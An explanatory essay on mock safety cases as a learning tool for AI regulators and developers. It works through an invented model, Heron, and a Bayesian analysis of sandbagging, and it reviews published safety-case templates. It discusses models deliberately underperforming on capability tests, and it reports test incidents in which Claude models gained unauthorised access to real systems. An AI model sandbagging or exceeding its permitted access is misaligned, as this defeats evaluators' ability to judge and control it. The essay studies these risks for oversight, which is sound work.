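# Mock safety cases for hypothetical future AI systems as a tool for regulator and developer learning

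## What a mock safety case is

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in Britain write safety cases to justify their operations to regulators. A mock safety case is a practice version about an invented, future or simplified system, and no real approval depends on it. Working through one is meant to help a developer and a regulator learn what evidence each of them would accept while a disagreement still has few consequences.

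Mock safety cases interest people who work on AI safety because full safety cases do not yet exist for the systems that worry them most. In August 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models far more capable than those of the day because too many scientific questions were open. It proposed starting on partial ones anyway.

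The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for a hazardous installation and its safety case) chooses how to meet it and argues that the chosen means are sufficient. The regulator of a fast-changing industry therefore does not have to write detailed rules that soon go out of date.

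Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without robust evidence that it works. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Mock safety cases share these weaknesses, and at best they train people in a practice whose effect on safety nobody has measured well.

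### The definition and its four parts

The most cited definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard. It appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for the ministry's project teams. Under this definition, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

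How compelling and comprehensible a case is depends on the reader, but its validity does not. A regulator can therefore be persuaded by an invalid argument or unconvinced by a valid one.

The ministry distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the whole argument and body of evidence, which grows from a project's concept stage until the equipment leaves service. The report summarizes the case for a particular milestone. An exercise about an invented system has no evidence to collect, so it produces something closer to a report, with the evidence described or made up.

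Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) They illustrate each part with an invented model:

- The objective is the level of safety that the developer must show. In their illustration the risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
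- The argument is a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objective.
- The evidence is whatever supports the claims, such as test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts.
- The scope is the system and the conditions for which the argument holds. Their model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free account can use it, and another AI system watches for misuse. The scope also allows for a certain amount of later improvement in the model's abilities, and beyond that margin the developer has to write a new case.

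The system is presumed unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. Buhl and colleagues also insist that the objective concern an outcome. A developer could truthfully say "We tested the model with the best available methods" about a dangerous model, because that statement describes a process.

### A fragment for an invented model

Claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out a safety case. The writer breaks a top claim into smaller claims, explains why these are enough to establish it, and attaches evidence to the lowest-level claims. Here is part of a mock safety case for Heron, an invented AI model that writes and runs software.

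- Top claim: for the next twelve months, Heron poses no unacceptable risk of a cyberattack on a power grid when business customers use it through the company's monitored online service.
  - Sub-claim on ability: Heron can neither carry out such an attack nor supply the steps that an amateur lacks. Evidence: Heron completed none of forty trial attacks on simulated grid networks.
  - Sub-claim on testing: the trials drew out the best that Heron can do. Evidence: an outside team trained Heron on similar tasks for six weeks, and it still completed none.
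  - Sub-claim on time: Heron will not gain the ability within the twelve months. Evidence: a forecast, from the record of five earlier models, of how far better tools and prompts will raise its scores.
- Argument: if Heron lacks the ability now, if the trials were a fair measure of it, and if the ability does not appear within the year, then selling access to Heron adds too little to the danger to matter.

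This is an inability argument, an argument that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The sub-claim on testing addresses the risk that the model deliberately underperformed on tests of its capabilities, which is called sandbagging, or that the testers did not try hard enough.

A reviewer would soon find defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, the evidence from the trials would be weaker if the simulated networks lacked the decades-old equipment on which real grids depend. If Heron were no use to an amateur but saved an expert attacker months of work, all three sub-claims could be true and the top claim false. The reviewer could build such doubts into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision.

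### Mock safety cases and their neighbours

Several other formats resemble the mock safety case, and people who report on them do not always keep them apart.

A template is a reusable argument structure that a developer would fill in with its own evidence. The fragment above would become a template if Heron's name, test results and forecast were removed. A sketch is a published partial safety case for a hypothetical AI system, with its gaps marked. AISI wanted its sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, because readers can more easily find the holes in a detailed argument. It acknowledged that a sketch full of guessed details therefore applies to fewer systems than a template does. A sketch can supply the text for a mock safety case, but it usually lacks a complete argument and a reviewer who has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

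A practice report on a real model is a developer's written argument about an existing system, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval. Anthropic's risk reports are an example. In them, Anthropic argues how large a risk its models pose, but claims less rigour than it would in a full safety case.

The remaining formats emphasize conversation more than the document. In pre-application engagement, a developer and a regulator meet and exchange documents before a formal application. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and firms work through a new technology together without a binding decision. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented scenario in their real or assigned roles. Medical regulators use mock submissions, which closely resemble mock safety cases. A mock submission is a practice application for an invented product, which the regulator's staff review.

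| Format | Is the system real? | Is a regulator present? | Does a decision follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock safety case | No: invented, future or simplified | Sometimes | No |
| Template | No particular system | Not needed | No |
| Sketch | No: hypothetical | Usually not | No |
| Practice report on a real model | Yes | Usually not | No approval, though the developer may act on it |
| Pre-application engagement | Yes, or in design | Yes | Later, on the formal application |
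| Regulatory sandbox | The technology is; the product may not be | Yes | None that binds |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually not | Sometimes | No |

The formats mix in practice, and a mock safety case can be the main activity in a sandbox. A safety case for an unbuilt system can still be a real one. The Ministry of Defence tells a project that is weighing several designs to begin a generic safety case, develop it for each design, and close off the versions for designs that it drops. A procurement decision depends on these safety cases, even though some of the equipment may never be built. When a system needs approval from outside the project, the safety case also records the regulator's acceptance or rejection. A mock safety case may contain a reviewer's opinion, but no company gains or loses permission to do anything because of it.

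### Five things to disagree about

A developer and a regulator who reach different verdicts on the same safety case may be disagreeing about quite different things.

1. *How much risk is acceptable.* The illustration by Buhl and colleagues sets a fixed number. The Ministry of Defence wants risks that are tolerable and also "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", so a developer that had met a fixed number could still owe further work if the work was cheap. Heron's fragment leaves the word "unacceptable" undefined, and the two sides could read it a thousandfold apart without noticing.

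2. *What the top claim should be.* The company might prefer to claim that Heron complies with its safety framework, an organisation-wide policy for managing the risks of all its advanced models. Buhl and colleagues accept that as a basis for a safety case but not as the whole of one. The developer must also show that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

3. *Whether the sub-claims suffice.* The expert attacker whom Heron saves months of work is a problem of this sort. So is a thief who copies the model and runs it without the company's monitoring.

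4. *Whether the evidence supports the sub-claims.* Forty failures in forty trials sound conclusive. Yet if Heron's true rate of success on such tasks were 7 per cent, it would still fail all forty about one time in twenty, since 0.93⁴⁰ is roughly 0.05. And that assumes the trials were independent and resembled real attacks. A success rate per trial is also a different quantity from a yearly probability of disaster. To get from one to the other the developer needs estimates of how many people would try, how often, and what would stop them.

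5. *What system and setting the case covers.* Habli and colleagues observe that work on frontier AI safety cases mostly treats the model in isolation from any particular deployment, while older safety cases concern a whole system in use, with its other software, hardware and human operators. A regulator of power grids might want a case about the control room in which engineers use Heron. The company might offer one about the model. Neither document would answer the other's question.

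It helps to distinguish disagreements about evidence from disagreements about how much risk the public should bear, because more testing can resolve only the first kind. An exercise that reveals a disagreement about acceptable risk is useful even if nobody changes their mind.

### Who asks AI developers for safety cases

As of December 2026, there is more demand for documents resembling safety cases than for actual safety cases. AISI's programme is the clearest request for actual safety cases, but it is a research programme and doesn't require developers to submit anything. In 2024 the institute planned to write safety case sketches, host discussions of them among companies and researchers, and have people try to find flaws in them. It had begun work with two frontier AI companies and several research groups. As of April 2026, its website listed only three posts on safety cases, the newest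 from February 2025. That list may not reflect private work, but it gives no sign that sketches have become a routine requirement.

By August 2024, two companies had written something like a safety case into their frameworks. AISI noted that Anthropic's plans for its more dangerous future models included "affirmative cases", and that one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection called for a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards). These passages are evidence of what the developers intended in 2024, but companies revise their frameworks, so they may not reflect current commitments.

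American states have asked developers for frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan, all of which would have made major developers publish protocols explaining how they assess and reduce risks and what security measures they take. A company can publish such a protocol without arguing that any particular model is safe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since become law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both with an early federal draft.

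Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who examines the model and what happens next:

- Under the MONITOR Act a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking.
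- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version from July 2026 would have had developers publish a report on each new frontier model, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

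Hashim and colleagues describe this in terms of tests, standards and verification and do not mention safety cases, but the burden of proof is similar. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants companies "to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to decide what evidence is sufficient. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem, but it would also give officials and developers time to practise on mock safety cases that would not count towards compliance.

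A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) sets nearer deadlines. Each company has agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors are due a month before the standards, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

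## Why a fictional case might expose disagreement about evidence, and why it might not

An auditor who starts work before a company has written its standards must still decide whether the evidence is good enough, and will do so by some private standard. The argument for mock safety cases begins from private standards of this sort. It has five premises:

1. Developers and regulators hold standards of evidence that they have never stated.
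2. Judging a concrete case makes them apply those standards in front of each other.
3. The writer of a fictional case can stipulate the facts, which separates disputes about standards from disputes about facts.
4. With no approval at stake, people speak more freely.
5. What they learn carries over to real cases.

Research on insurers and judges gives decent support to the idea that experts have unstated standards and reveal them when they judge cases. Research on mock juries gives weaker support for expecting the results of an exercise to carry over to real decisions. Conditions that make people more candid in an exercise may also make their behaviour there a poor guide to what they do under pressure.

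### A low score, read two ways

Take Heron again, the invented model from the fragment above, and shrink its safety case to a single test of whether it can attack a power grid. The developer and the regulator agree on these figures, all of them invented:

- Before the test, the probability that Heron is capable of the attack is 20 per cent.
- An incapable model scores low 95 per cent of the time.
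- A capable model that tries its best scores low 5 per cent of the time, through bad luck or a clumsy test. Call this the honest error.
- A capable model that sandbags always scores low.
- Heron may go on sale only if the probability that it is capable is below 5 per cent.

Heron scores low. The developer and the regulator have never discussed how likely Heron would be to sandbag if it were capable. The developer puts this at 2 per cent and the regulator at 30 per cent. Each then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how likely Heron is to be capable given the low score, dividing the probability that Heron is capable and scores low by the total probability of a low score.

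| Step | Developer (sandbagging 2%) | Regulator (sandbagging 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model scores low | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335 |
| Heron is capable and scores low | 0.20 × 0.069 = 0.0138 | 0.20 × 0.335 = 0.067 |
| Heron is incapable and scores low | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Heron is capable, given the low score | 0.0138 ÷ 0.7738 ≈ 1.8% | 0.067 ÷ 0.827 ≈ 8.1% |

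The developer would sell Heron and the regulator would stop it, although they agree about the score, the test and the limit.

Reducing the test's honest error would do little to ease the regulator's doubt, because almost all of the doubt that remains concerns a model that fails on purpose, which this improvement doesn't address. Suppose the developer spends six months cutting the honest error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. For the regulator, a capable model now scores low with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.307, and the final figure is 0.0614 ÷ 0.8214, or about 7.5 per cent. Even an honest error of zero would leave the regulator at 7.3 per cent.

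Evidence about sandbagging would settle the matter. The regulator's figure falls to exactly 5 per cent when a capable model scores low 20 per cent of the time, because 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.76) = 0.05. If *s* is the probability of sandbagging, then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05 = 0.20, so *s* ≈ 0.158. The developer therefore has to persuade the regulator that the probability of sandbagging is below about 16 per cent. The two could then reach the same decision even if their estimates of that probability still differed by a factor of nearly eight.

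Heron's safety case listed the outside team's six weeks of training as evidence. That training is relevant to this number because a model with a hidden ability would have to keep hiding it through training that rewarded its use. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to need more evidence from inside models or from their training, because advanced systems may change their behaviour to pass tests.

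### Standards that people hold without knowing it

Real reviewers do not have a probability of sandbagging in mind, so they may not have any standard to expose. The insurance industry offers a good test. Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgments to vary, and the median answer was 10 per cent. At one insurer, however, the prices that underwriters set for identical policies differed by a median of 55 per cent, and claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims by 43 per cent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

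In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explained that researchers constructed realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud and had about fifty underwriters price them. The invented cases exposed a disagreement among the underwriters that the people running the business had not suspected.

But underwriters can quote different prices without having different standards. An underwriter who would quote another figure for the same file next month has no stable standard to discover. Researchers can check for this by repeating cases. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which 81 British judges each made bail decisions in 41 hypothetical cases. The cases varied in nine respects, such as the seriousness of the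 offence, and seven were duplicates, which let the researchers measure each judge's consistency. The judges also ranked the nine factors by importance, so the researchers could compare these rankings with the judges' decisions.

Across many studies of this kind, people are moderately consistent in their judgments. They rely on about three factors, usually fewer than they are given, and are poor at stating how much weight they give to each. They are better at recognising their own pattern of judgment among other people's. An official who cannot say what would count as enough evidence about sandbagging might therefore recognise it on seeing it. The studies also suggest that one mock safety case is too few, because it takes several variants, with at least one repeated, to tell whether an official is applying a stable standard or judging by mood.

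Buhl and colleagues observe that AI experts already disagree about how much assurance current techniques provide, and they expect the disagreement to grow as systems advance. They hope explicit arguments will help people say what they disagree about. Whether this happens depends on what reviewers have to write down, because similar verdicts can rest on different reasoning. Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist whose work Dhami and Mumpower review, studied pairs of people who judged the same cases, and researchers in his tradition call this "false agreement".

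Heron can illustrate false agreement. A second regulator might also put sandbagging at 30 per cent but think, before the test, that Heron has only a 5 per cent chance of being capable. This regulator ends at about 1.8 per cent, the same figure as the developer, and both approve the sale. If they then assess a stronger model that both consider 20 per cent likely to be capable, the developer ends at 1.8 per cent and the regulator at 8.1 per cent, and the developer does not understand why they no longer agree. Asking for a probability on each sub-claim, rather than recording only verdicts, would have revealed the disagreement during the Heron exercise.

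### A shared object for several professions

A safety case also has to make sense to people with different training. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, by Teixeira and co-authors, describes it as a "boundary object", something that several professions can work on together while each understands it in its own way. The paper takes the idea from studies of how scientific cultures collaborate, and illustrates it with the development of radio transmitters in the Second World War. Physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamic theory, engineers as a problem of inputs and outputs, and governments as something they needed to win the war.

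An applied scientist would see a safety case as a set of evaluations to build, a theorist as a list of gaps in knowledge, and a policymaker as something to write into law. Teixeira and co-authors are writing about real safety cases but, like AISI, they think nobody can yet make a robust one for sufficiently advanced AI. That leaves fictional cases as the only ones these professions could work on together now.

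A boundary object can hide a disagreement as easily as reveal it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* calls "AI safety" itself a boundary object because the term lets communities share a loose understanding without agreeing on a definition. A model could be safe under California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and still violate the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Likewise, a lawyer and a machine-learning researcher might both agree with the sentence "the trials were a fair measure of Heron" and mean different things by it.

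If the physicists and engineers had misunderstood each other, the transmitter would have failed and they would have found out. A fictional safety case has no comparable test. Dhami and Mumpower point out that studies with hypothetical cases have no outcome to check the judgments against. A mock safety case can show that the developer and the regulator disagree about sandbagging, but not which of them is right.

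### Fixing the facts

Hammond's best-known applied work shows what separating facts from standards can achieve. In 1974 the Denver police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they considered better at stopping a person from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said these were outlawed dum-dum bullets. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets, which mixed questions about what a bullet should do with questions about what each bullet did.

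Hammond and Leonard Adelman first identified the three effects that mattered to the policymakers: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Then they had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. They gave the three effects equal weight and found a bullet that stopped people better than the one in use and was less likely to injure them or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

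A fictional case makes the same separation easy. The organiser can tell both sides that the probability of sandbagging is 10 per cent, which puts the probability that Heron is capable at about 3.7 per cent. If the regulator still refuses, the two sides disagree about more than sandbagging. The regulator may not really accept the 5 per cent limit, or may distrust any calculation of this kind.

Yet the ballistics experts in Denver could assess real bullets, whereas nobody can look up how often a capable model would sandbag. An organiser who writes "10 per cent" into the file gives participants a fact they would lack in a real decision. They may leave pleased to have agreed, but only about a case in which the hardest question was already answered. The problem is worst for inability arguments, which assert that something is absent. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur,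 1981) illustrates this with an imaginary opponent of apple juice, who claims that drinking five gallons a year does some harm to the body. A panel of judges would struggle to establish that it does none.

An organiser can avoid much of this problem by stipulating evidence instead of conclusions. The file would describe the six weeks of training and the unchanged score, and each participant would work out what that implies about sandbagging, which shows how they reason from incomplete evidence. The organiser would then fix the probability of sandbagging and ask for a second verdict, to see what participants would do without that uncertainty.

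Some philosophers doubt that facts and standards can be separated. Heather Douglas argues that values belong in the inner workings of science, and that admitting this would allow more open discussion of what goes into scientific judgments. On this view, the regulator's 30 per cent estimate of sandbagging might include some caution, because officials who would be blamed for a blackout may demand more proof before they call sandbagging unlikely. An exercise could check for this by changing only the harm. If the regulator's estimate drops when the target is a coffee chain's website instead of a power grid, some of the original estimate reflected caution.

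Identifying a disagreement may not reduce it. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried participants' median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found whose answer would be known by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups.

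However, the participants did find that they disagreed about evidence. The worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics tended to distrust such arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. A developer's theoretical argument that its model is not sandbagging is unlikely to persuade a regulator who thinks like the sceptics, and it would be useful to learn that from an exercise.

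### Candour without stakes

A fictional case can make candour easier because no approval is at stake. A developer can admit the weakest point in an argument about Heron without delaying a product, and an official can say "I don't know how I would judge this" without alarming a company's investors. But both may still hold back, since they may meet again over a real application, and the official has reason to worry that the company will quote whatever was said.

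American federal courts take this worry seriously enough that they decide only real disputes and do not advise on "a hypothetical state of facts", a phrase quoted in Justia's *Judicial Power and Jurisdiction Cases and Controversies*. In one case, also published by Justia, a union and some of its foreign members wanted an assurance that a statute would not apply to them in future. The Supreme Court declined, calling such questions "too remote and abstract" in advance of a concrete case. Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts* sets out one common argument against advisory opinions, which is that judges who give them would prejudge the law without concrete facts and might then be biased in later litigation.

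A regulator with cautious lawyers could react in the same way and answer every question about Heron with "it would depend on the evidence". Regulators have more freedom than courts, since they routinely publish guidance about cases that have not arisen. An agency could also have its reviewers write individual, anonymous verdicts before any discussion, and state that the verdicts are not binding. Each of these steps makes it easier for reviewers to be honest, but also makes the answer less useful to the developer, who wanted to know what the agency would accept and has learned only what four anonymous reviewers thought.

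People may also put less effort into a decision that has no real consequences. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) reviews the long debate about this in mock jury research. It quotes critics who ask whether anyone would take seriously a study of how heavy weights feel if the participants only imagined lifting them. Other research has found that people reason in more complex ways when they have to justify their decisions, and a student filling in a questionnaire for course credit has little to justify.

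Bornstein and McCabe respond that real jurors also reason hypothetically when they ask what would follow if a witness were telling the truth. They have also seen mock jurors take the task seriously and argue heatedly about fictional people. The research on accountability suggests that having reviewers defend their verdict on Heron to colleagues who have read the file would be an easy way to improve a mock safety case.

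### From the exercise to the real decision

Jury research gives mixed evidence on whether people behave in a mock case as they would in a real one, and some of it suggests that they don't. Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, ran three experiments in which some participants believed their judgment would decide what happened to the defendant and others knew the study was only research. Those who believed the consequences were real returned more guilty verdicts in all three experiments, and in one they also remembered more of the evidence. In another, the attractiveness of the defendant's character influenced verdicts only among those who knew it was only research.

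Bornstein and McCabe distinguish two ways in which a simulation can go wrong, and the experiments show both. If the lack of real consequences shifts every verdict in the same direction, a developer can allow for it. For example, a developer who saw officials treat Heron leniently can expect them to be stricter in a real case. If the lack of consequences changes which evidence people attend to, as it did with the defendant's character, no simple correction will work. The developer may prepare the evidence that impressed people in the exercise and find that it has little influence on the real decision.

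Making a simulation more realistic does not reliably help. Bermant, McGuire and colleagues (1974), in *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research*, found that the realism of a simulated trial systematically changed jurors' responses, but the most common verdict in the most realistic version differed from that of the actual trial. Bornstein and McCabe, citing an earlier review by Bornstein, hold that realism makes little difference to the results. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, notes that some of the most prominent recent programmes of jury research have reached opposing conclusions.

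Regulators differ from jurors in ways that should help. Like the underwriters, they are professionals who judge many cases, and they can compare an invented file with real ones. But they also face pressures that juries don't. A minister may want the investment, a rival company may already have launched, and a newspaper may be looking for somebody to blame. These pressures could push a decision either way, so we cannot infer from the jury experiments whether a regulator who turned down Heron at 8.1 per cent in an exercise would do the same in office.

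Stillwell (2025) proposes restoring the missing stakes by deceiving participants. In a "placebo trial", jurors would hear a simulated case that they believed was real and in which the correct verdict was an acquittal. The equivalent for AI would be a sham application to a regulator. So few companies build frontier models that officials would probably notice an unknown applicant. If they did not, they would spend months of work and public money on the application, and would trust the next applicant less.

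Hammond's test for whether results carry over was whether the statistical properties of the practice task matched those of the real one, which is more demanding than surface realism. For a study of how 21 highway engineers judge safety, he and his colleagues used 40 highways and took most of their features from official records. Nobody can do this for advanced AI, because there is no body of past safety cases to sample from, so organisers have to borrow from other industries.

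Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that their developers cannot trust, thinks such borrowing from safety engineering misleads. Safety engineers mostly deal with very complicated systems whose parts they can understand, such as aircraft, and the difficulty is managing the complexity. An AI system may be a fairly simple arrangement around a model that nobody understands, and the danger comes from an adversary, either a malicious user or the model itself. Methods for arguing that a system is safe against an adversary exist but are still experimental.

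In the Heron calculation, the honest error is a fault that safety engineers know how to reduce, but sandbagging is the work of an adversary. A reviewer from the nuclear industry might ask for a more reliable test and get it, but that would only lower the answer from 8.1 to 7.5 per cent.

Critics replied to Shlegeris that the lack of a strong safety case reflects a gap in current knowledge that alignment research is supposed to fill. Shlegeris conceded that one could in theory write a safety case that never treats the AI as an adversary. His objection applies more to borrowed content than to the exercise itself, since an organiser can invent a model that sandbags. But it does mean that the success of a mock safety case for a reactor is weak evidence that one would work for Heron.

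Even a lesson that carries over can do harm if developers apply it too literally. Buhl and colleagues suggest templates as a way to save work, and regulators may publish the standard arguments they prefer. Buhl and colleagues also warn that inadequate safety cases may sometimes pass because review is subjective. If a regulator published Heron's file as an example of good practice, the next developer would have a strong incentive to keep the structure, change the names and run whatever tests fill the gaps. Writers of safety cases are already prone to confirmation bias, and a case that has passed gives them a list of things to confirm.

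Keeping the files secret would prevent copying but limit the benefit to the people who took part. A regulator could instead publish two versions of the Heron case, one in which the outside team trained the model for six weeks and one in which it only tried different prompts. Each would include the reviewers' verdict and reasons. A developer could still copy the successful version, but would have to read why the other one failed.

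## Published sketches of safety cases for AI systems

Researchers have published sketches of safety cases for AI systems since 2024. Several came from a programme that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced in August of that year. AISI wanted sketches for models more advanced than any that existed then, focused on the risk that people would lose control of them. Its partners included Apollo Research, which worked on tests of a model's internal workings, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which worked on the kinds of evidence a safety case might use.

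A sketch of this sort has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Researchers disagreed widely about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, whether people could supervise models that surpassed them, and whether mathematical proofs of safety were practical for frontier models. AISI thought these disagreements were a reason to start early. It also pointed out that if a red team fails to break a safeguard, the developer still has to argue that the team was capable and had good reason to try.

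*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it is also the first to fail as models become more capable.

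### Arguing that a model cannot help hackers

Developers who cite a low test score as a sign that a model is safe are making an inability argument, usually without spelling it out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) spelled it out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template fits any model with weak hacking skills, and its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably, and a number would make the evidence look more rigorous than it is.

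The argument first divides cyberattacks into known and novel types. The developer cannot test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it instead plans to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters to this plan and leave both unanswered. The harm could happen faster than the monitoring can catch it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

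For known attacks, the argument has three main steps:

1. *Risk models.* A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI helps somebody without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer tests the easiest risk models and infers that a model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
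2. *Proxy tasks.* Nobody can let a model attack a real power station, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer measures how well people at each level of skill do without the model.
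3. *Evaluations.* The developer runs the model on these tasks, either as an automated agent or alongside a person, and shows that it scores below the threshold. It must also show that the testers drew out the model's full ability by giving it tools, trying many prompts and training it further on similar tasks.

In this argument, a low score implies that the model is bad at the exercises, so it cannot give a non-expert the skills of an apprentice, and therefore there is no unacceptable risk from known attacks.

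The step from easy risk models to hard ones looks weak because, as with Heron, a model that is useless to a novice could still help an expert. Goemans and colleagues are more worried about the proxy tasks. Volunteers in an experiment lack the motivation of real attackers, and a company in a hurry to release a model may prefer tasks that the model fails. They also assume, without evidence, that they have identified everything that matters about the choice of tasks and every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability.

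The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work should attach probabilities, which could make a large difference. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of seven claims: that it chose the right risk models, that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the thresholds are right, that the tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model, that the testers made no errors, that they drew out the model's full ability, and that the model did not sandbag. If these claims are independent, the probability that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent is the probability that the argument contains a false step, though the model may still be safe in that case.

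Some of the template's assumptions soon became outdated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that current models could sandbag, and described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfigured test environment connected them to the internet. In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. The models were running without their cyber safeguards. An inability argument claims that a model could not cause the harm in question even without any safeguards, so a developer would struggle to make one for these models.

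The AI Security Institute warned in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. It expected that developers of more capable models would need to argue from safeguards as well.

### Arguing that safeguards deter attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented AI assistant that would help an attacker if it answered every question. The top claim of the safety case is that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The case covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, uses automatic filters to block dangerous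 questions and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round the safeguards).

The main evidence is time. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team records how long it takes to get useful answers to them. A separate team measures how much time a user would lose by having to replace a banned account. The developer then feeds the results into a formula for the expected harm per year:

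R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the probability that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The harm that the assistant adds is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. In this model, the safeguards delay the attacker, who reaches the same probability of success later, if at all.

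Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that novices make ten attempts a year, that a success would kill 1,000 people, and that nobody succeeds without the assistant. With an unguarded assistant, a novice who keeps going for 60 days has a 10 per cent chance of success, and anyone who gives up sooner has none. If half of the novices last 60 days, the expected toll is 10 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 500 deaths a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, novices must last 150 days to have the same chance. The expected toll then falls to 50 deaths a year if 5 per cent of them last that long, or to 200 if 20 per cent do.

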